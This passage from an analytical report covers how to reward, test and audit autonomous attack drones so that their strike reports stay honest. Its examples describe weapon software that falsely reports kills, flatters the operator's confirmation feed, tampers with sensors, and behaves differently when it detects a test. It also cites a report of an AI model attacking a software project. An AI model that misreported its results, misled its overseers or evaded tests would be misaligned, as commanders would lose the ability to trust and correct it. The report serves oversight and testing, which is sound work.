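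False claims are harder to deter after a complete miss, because an honest report then earns nothing. With r = 0 and a penalty of 40, checks have to catch more than half of the false claims. With no penalty, an honest report never earns more than a false one, however much checking is done, because a crew that is caught gets the same zero it would have earned by admitting the miss. An army that only withholds rewards for false claims therefore gives its crews no reason to stop submitting them.

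The share of false claims that are caught, a, is also smaller than the share of claims that are checked. The analysts in Kyiv watch every video, but they can't catch a false claim if the clips don't contain the evidence. The satellite analyst from the earlier examples recognises 90% of failures, so catching half of the false claims about misses would require images of 56% of strikes. Raising the penalty from 40 to 120 lowers the share that must be caught to a quarter, which requires images of only 28% of strikes.

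Heavier penalties have a drawback, because that analyst also misses 20% of real kills. If the army penalises every claim the analyst rejects, a crew with a real kill loses about 9 points on average under either arrangement. Under the heavier penalty, fewer honest crews lose points, but each loses 160 instead of 80. It would be fairer to penalise a crew only when an image shows a working tank, and to award no points for unclear cases.

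Even if checks catch enough false claims on average, lying may still score higher than honesty for some kinds of strike. Suppose checks catch 45% of false "destroyed" claims near the front and 10% of those far behind it, and each area produces half the claims. The average is 27.5%, above the 25% required for damaged tanks. But a false claim from far behind the front earns 32 points on average, against 20 for an honest one. Crews would notice this, and a training algorithm would find it by trial and error. The army therefore has to meet the condition separately for every kind of strike that the crew or the software can tell apart.

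Some strikes can't be checked. A Ukrainian drone operator told Shevko that his unit flew 10 or 15 kilometres into the Russian rear, where it often couldn't confirm a hit and so earned nothing. Withholding rewards keeps unconfirmed hits out of the records but discourages useful missions. One remedy is to reward other units for reconnaissance that could confirm the hits. By October 2025, DELTA's reporting covered reconnaissance more than 20 kilometres beyond the front, with extra incentives for the units that did it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*.

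### Paying a machine for checked results

The same condition applies to an autonomous weapon if R, r and P are rewards in training. A drone that has exploded can't be penalized, so the penalty has to lower the score of its software version. Basing the reward on the weapon's own report takes no extra work and gives a result within seconds, but a is zero and every undetected lie earns the full reward.

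Suppose the army instead rewards a version only when the satellite analyst sees a kill. The analyst sees one after 80% of successes and 10% of failures, so a version with a true success rate p scores 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.7p. Version A, the honest one that destroys 60% of launchers, scores 0.52. Version C, which destroys 50% and disguises most of its failures, scores 0.45. The ranking is now correct despite the analyst's many mistakes, because C's disguises don't affect them. Errors that the weapon can't influence make the reward less accurate but don't change which version scores higher.

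This approach requires more data. If every check were perfect, the army would need about 385 checked strikes with each version for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level. With this analyst, it needs about 800. If it can check only one strike in ten, it would need to launch each version about 8,000 times. An army with fewer launches could train on true outcomes in a simulator, where they are always known, and reserve its checked strikes for testing the simulator's accuracy.

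The army should leave unchecked strikes out of training rather than count them as failures. If they count as failures, the software may learn to choose targets that are easy to photograph, much as crews have less reason to fly deep missions that earn no points. Leaving strikes out is safe only if the weapon can't influence which ones get checked. If a random draw selects a strike and the analyst can't find the site because the drone reported the wrong coordinates, that strike should count as a failure.

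Independent assessment still takes hours or weeks. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed faster feedback in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A person rates the agent's actions without waiting for their results. The agent carries out one action, and the person rates another, drawn independently from those the agent might have chosen. If the action the agent carries out corrupts the rating, the benefit goes to whichever action the person was rating.

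For example, suppose the drone can fly a plain approach, which deserves a rating of 0.6, or a flattering one, which deserves 0.3. Flying the flattering approach also distorts what the evaluator sees and adds 0.5 to any rating it gives. If the evaluator rates the approach that the drone flew, the flattering one scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. Now suppose the evaluator rates an approach drawn independently of the one flown, and the drone flies each kind half the time. Half the ratings of each kind are then inflated, so both averages rise by 0.25, to 0.85 for the plain approach and 0.55 for the flattering one, and the plain approach still leads by 0.3.

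This works only if the corruption raises all ratings equally. Software that could raise the ratings of flattering plans only would still benefit from doing so. The evaluator also has to judge a plan without seeing how it turns out.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, which trains an agent on an evaluator's rating of how promising each step looks and gives it no reward for what the step leads to later. The agent therefore has no incentive to take a step now because it sets up cheating later. In small simulated worlds, including one that represented sensor tampering, this method prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. However, the agent won't learn a good plan if the evaluator can't see why it is good.

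| Source of the reward | Delay | Labels from 1,000 strikes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weapon's own report | Seconds | 1,000, any of which may be false | A strong incentive to misreport |
| Independent assessment of one strike in ten | Hours to weeks | 100, with errors | Images, analysts and many more launches |
| Decoupled approval | Minutes | 1,000 opinions and no outcomes | About 33 hours of rating at two minutes each, and good plans that evaluators don't recognise |

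Decoupled approval and independent assessment seem best used together. Approval can guide daily training, while the checked strikes show whether the evaluators judge well. If evaluators favour steep dives and the satellite images show that steep dives fail more often, the army should correct the evaluators before training another version.

### Vetoes and recalls

In the earlier example of the target-confirmation feed, misleading the operator doubled the drone's score, because approved strikes earned 0.9 points on average and stopped ones earned zero. The army can remove this difference by giving a stopped strike the points it would have earned on average if it had gone ahead, so that the drone averages 0.9 whether or not it misleads the operator.

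Rewarding stopped strikes as much as completed ones could make the drone too passive. It could show the operator farm lorries all day and collect its points without ever finding a launcher. The credit therefore has to depend on what an independent source finds the object to be, and the operator's consent should earn nothing. A companion drone can often identify the object, since a stopped strike leaves it intact.

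Suppose a drone scores 0.6 points for each real launcher it finds, whether it attacks the launcher or the operator stops the strike. For each lorry, it scores zero if the operator stops the strike and loses a point if it hits the lorry. Half the objects it finds are launchers and half are lorries. The operator wrongly approves strikes on 10% of the lorries when the feed is candid and 95% when it is flattering. A candid drone then averages 0.25 points per object, a flattering one loses 0.175, and one that shows the operator nothing gets zero, so the drone does best by searching and reporting candidly.

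These scores don't make the drone too cautious either. With an accurate feed, it scores higher on average by showing the operator any object with more than a one in seven chance of being a launcher. If the penalty for hitting a lorry were ten points, that threshold would rise to 62.5%. How passive the drone becomes therefore depends mostly on the penalty the army sets for hitting the wrong target, and a commander might want the higher threshold near a town but not in an empty desert.

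The drone still does better if the operator stops it after a bad approach has cut the chance of success to 30%, because a stopped strike on a launcher earns 0.6. Basing the credit on the conditions of each approach would reduce this problem but not remove it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined this kind of compensation in *Corrigibility* and found that an agent that is indifferent to being stopped also has no reason to keep the stop button working.

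The weapon therefore shouldn't control the confirmation channel. The operator's pictures should come from another aircraft, or from a camera module that the flight software can't alter, and the stop command should reach the fuze without passing through the software that plans the attack. If jamming blocks the separate channel on 30% of approaches and the drone must then hold fire, the army loses those attacks. But the commander can foresee that loss and decide where to accept it, and further training won't increase it.

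An army should also use the failures that independent checks find when it decides which software versions to recall. If it used reported failures, it would withdraw A, which reports its failures accurately, and keep C. A unit that reports a fault should get replacement weapons, so that reporting doesn't leave it with fewer drones. A vendor that discloses a fault early should pay a smaller penalty than one whose fault the army discovers. It should still earn less than a vendor whose weapon works, because otherwise it could profit by selling bad drones and disclosing the faults.

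## Testing a weapon's reports before and during use

Even an army that rewards only verified results needs to know what a weapon reports when it fails. An accuracy trial may not reveal this, because testers can count destroyed launchers without reading the weapon's status messages. A trial of the reports' honesty compares each message with what happened to the target, and failed strikes provide its most useful data.

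### A trial of report honesty

The testers put hidden instruments in each target launcher. A pressure gauge records whether the warhead exploded nearby, and a recorder wired to the fire-control electronics shows whether the launcher still works. Nobody reads the instruments until the drone's report has been filed, and neither the crew nor the vendor can reach them. Some of the targets are plywood copies or old wrecks.

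The testers also make some strikes fail, for example by replacing the explosive with inert filler of the same weight. If they instead switched off the fuze through a setting in the drone's computer, the software could read that setting. The trial would then show only how the software reports a failure it already has on record.

Any report of "destroyed" for a working launcher, a decoy or a wreck counts as false. The main score is the share of failures that the drone reports as failures, or as "unknown" if it could not tell. A drone that always reported "unknown" would get a perfect score, so the testers also need to count how often it gives useful information after a success. A one-way drone can usually truthfully report no more than "exploded on target, effect unknown".

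The target-confirmation feed needs a separate trial, in which the drones can pull up before impact so that none are destroyed. One group of operators sees only what the drones transmitted, and another sees everything their cameras recorded. If the first group approves strikes on 80% of farm lorries and the second on 10%, the feed is misleading, whatever the cause.

### How many failures are enough

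If a drone reports a fraction q of its failures as successes, the chance of seeing no false report in n failures is (1 − q)^n. For q = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A drone that makes no false report in 300 failed strikes therefore has a rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same limit.)

If 60% of strikes succeed, the testers need about 750 launches to get 300 failures. If they deliberately make half the launches fail, and 40% of the rest fail on their own, they need only about 430.

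A single false report among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. A trial that allows one false report needs about 473 failures to keep the limit at 1%, and the testers have to choose that size beforehand. If they continue until the figures look good, they no longer have 95% confidence. The 300-failure trial, which allows no false reports, also rejects many fairly good weapons. A drone that falsely reports success after 0.5% of its failures would fail this trial 78% of the time.

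Some decisions need much less evidence. With the figures from section 1, a report can justify CONFIRMED if the drone reports "destroyed" after no more than 7.5% of its failures. Establishing that takes 39 failures without a false report, or about 98 launches.

These limits apply only to the mix of failures in the trial. If the 300 failures are 75 misses, 75 duds, 75 decoys and 75 hits that did too little damage, the limit for each kind is 3.9%. If the trial included no bunkers, it gives no limit for bunkers. A drone could pass and then misreport every failed strike on a bunker, and if bunkers accounted for a fifth of its failures in combat, its true misreporting rate would be 20%.

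### What simulation can replace

Simulation is good for testing the reporting software. Engineers can run the real program on recorded or artificial sensor data, cut the radio link at a thousand different heights, and check that the status is never "destroyed" when the link fails 200 metres up. They can also search for the approach that makes a failure look most like a success. Doing that search with real drones would use up far too many of them.

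A simulator can't reveal effects that its builders left out. Suppose engineers simulate 30,000 failures and find no false report. The rate is then below 0.01% in the simulator, but if dust on the lens causes most false reports and the simulator has no dust, that figure doesn't apply to the battlefield. Engineers still need live strikes to learn how real smoke, radios and warheads behave, and to test the simulator. If it predicted 12 reports of "unknown" in 100 strikes and the live strikes produced 40, engineers should correct it before using its other results.

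### Why a pass may not carry over

The enemy, the weather and the targets will differ from those on the range, and the software may change too. An army that updated its drones every month and repeated the 750-launch trial each time would use up 9,000 drones a year. It can replay the sensor recordings from the old trial through the new software at almost no cost. That would reveal a changed rule for lost links, but not a changed flight path, because the recordings contain only what the old version filmed. Each update therefore also needs some live strikes.

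A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on replays of a test in which one of Anthropic's models had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less, but they also more often identified the situation as a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it.

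These findings are about general-purpose language models, so they are relevant to a weapon whose mission software runs on such a model, but not to a narrow seeker network.

Narrow software can still behave differently on a test range than in the field if an engineer or a training process makes it respond to a cue. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had written software, far simpler than a language model, that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the full emissions controls only during those tests. A drone's program could likewise detect a range from its coordinates or the absence of jamming, and a trained program could learn to respond to such a cue without anyone intending it.

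Testers can check whether a drone's reports depend on cues that it is being tested by varying those cues. They could fly half the trial with the range's usual coordinates and radio signals, and half with false coordinates and the jamming expected in combat. If the drone misreports none of 150 failures in the first half and 12 of 150 in the second, the trial conditions were affecting its reports. Jamming might cause errors even if the drone isn't responding to cues of a test, so the testers should then change one cue at a time.

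### What the rules require

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed it. It is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

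People disagree about how much the revision will matter. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped write the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change.

The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy that adapts, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for testing and for collecting data once a weapon is in service. Lawyers must review each purchase or modification for consistency with the law of war.

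Under the directive's definitions, these duties seem not to cover false strike reports, although a tester could read them that way. The directive defines failure broadly, including decoys and software errors, but it defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that nobody meant to attack. A drone that misses the right launcher and reports it destroyed has caused no unintended engagement. Similarly, tests after an update must show that "critical safety features" still work, and a programme office could reasonably argue that the status message isn't one.

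The example drone might also avoid the directive's strictest review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A drone that attacks only the individual target its operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and does not need their approval, although the testing rules still apply. If the same drone attacks unless the operator objects, it probably counts as autonomous. One software setting could therefore determine whether the drone needs the review, which the deputy secretary can waive in urgent cases.

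The memorandum comes closer to addressing false reports. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's outcomes and correct it. However, it doesn't require the evidence about those outcomes to come from outside the system, so a headquarters that monitored its drones through their own status messages could claim to comply. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods by early October, and some of these methods may stay classified.

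Congress has added or proposed other duties. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved a later defence bill with further rules on autonomous weapons. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This requirement would help with a false report only after someone had discovered it.

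Outside the United States, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. This review can go wrong if the figures on who was hit come from the weapon's own reports. At the United Nations, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement and left open whether any rules would be binding. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat, so binding rules are unlikely before late 2028.

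None of these public rules requires anyone to verify a strike report independently of the weapon. The closest is the US assessment rule (section 2), which allows a rating no higher than POSSIBLE for an airburst supported only by a mission report. An unpublished rule may exist, since the June memorandum has a classified annex and other countries disclose little. Outsiders also can't see what happens in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

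*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends systematic analysis after missions to learn where autonomous systems fail. It also recommends gaining experience with autonomy in the military's own exercises, which would be a good place to test whether a weapon's reports are truthful. An army could require both in its contracts without waiting for a new directive.

### Checks in service

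A workable schedule might look like this:

| When | What the army checks | What follows from a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new version's first strikes | Every strike, until independent sources have confirmed 39 failures | Nobody relies on the version's reports |
| Every month | 65 reports of success, drawn at random after the drone has sent them | Closer inspection, then perhaps suspension |
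| Every update | Old recordings replayed through the new version, and live strikes that a random draw divides between old and new | The army returns to the old version |
| Every three months | Pictures of launchers known to be intact, mixed into the analysts' ordinary work | The army retrains or replaces the analysts |
| Every year | A new trial with fresh decoys and current enemy tactics | The version loses its approval |

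The monthly number of checks is based on the satellite analyst described in earlier sections, who recognises 90% of failures. If 5% of the drone's success reports are false, checking 65 at random gives a 95% chance that the analyst will reject at least one false report. For version C, whose success reports are false 44% of the time, six checks would be enough to give the same chance.

A rejection doesn't prove that a report was false, because this analyst also fails to recognise 20% of real kills. The analyst would reject about 15 of the 65 reports, and only about three of those 15 would be false. Somebody with better evidence, perhaps from inspectors or a second satellite pass, needs to examine all 15.

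The army should decide before the first strike what will trigger a suspension. Suppose the trigger is three confirmed false reports in a month's 65 checks, and the closer inspection makes no mistakes. If 10% of a drone's success reports are false, this rule would suspend it in 94% of months. At 5%, it would do so in 56% of months, and at 1%, in about 2%. Even the drone at 1% would have a 22% chance of being suspended at least once in a year, so the army needs a quick way to lift a suspension.

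The army should act on other triggers without waiting for a monthly count. It should suspend the version after one confirmed case of software altering a recorded value. If evidence is unobtainable for more than a quarter of the strikes the auditors sample, the army should stop relying on the reports until the auditors can obtain it.

An army can stop trusting a weapon's reports without grounding the weapon. This disrupts operations little, since the drones keep flying and every target stays on the list until somebody checks it. Any duty intelligence officer should be able to order it. It is also the better first response when decoys might explain the false reports, because the army can then run the attribution tests before deciding whether to withdraw the version.

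Grounding a version can lead to deaths if the troops have no replacement. An independent test office should be able to order a grounding, and the operational commander should be able to postpone it for a fixed period, say 72 hours, by giving written reasons. The vendor, the programme office and the unit that earns credit for the strikes should not be able to lift the grounding. The 2023 directive names the officials who approve a weapon, but it doesn't set a rate of false reports that would end the approval or specify who would have to act.

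### Signs that an audit has become a formality

- **The analysts never reject anything.** If they miss 20% of real kills, the chance of no rejections in 65 checks is about one in two million. They are probably copying the drone's reports.
- **The unit knows which strikes the auditors will check.** It may learn this from the satellite timetable as easily as from a leaked list.
- **Strikes without evidence disappear from the results.** An audit that draws 65 strikes, finds pictures of 30 and announces that all 30 passed has left out more than half its sample.
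- **The audited version is out of date.** The certificate covers version 4.1 and the drones in the field run version 4.3.
- **All the failures in the trial are easy to report.** A drone that crashes 500 metres short gives its software little chance to claim a hit.
- **The vendor supplies the targets, the instruments or the program that calculates the score.**
- **The trigger moves after the results arrive.** Three false reports were enough for suspension until a popular weapon produced four.
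- **Every suspension ends in a waiver,** and nobody goes back to the launchers that the suspended version had reported destroyed.
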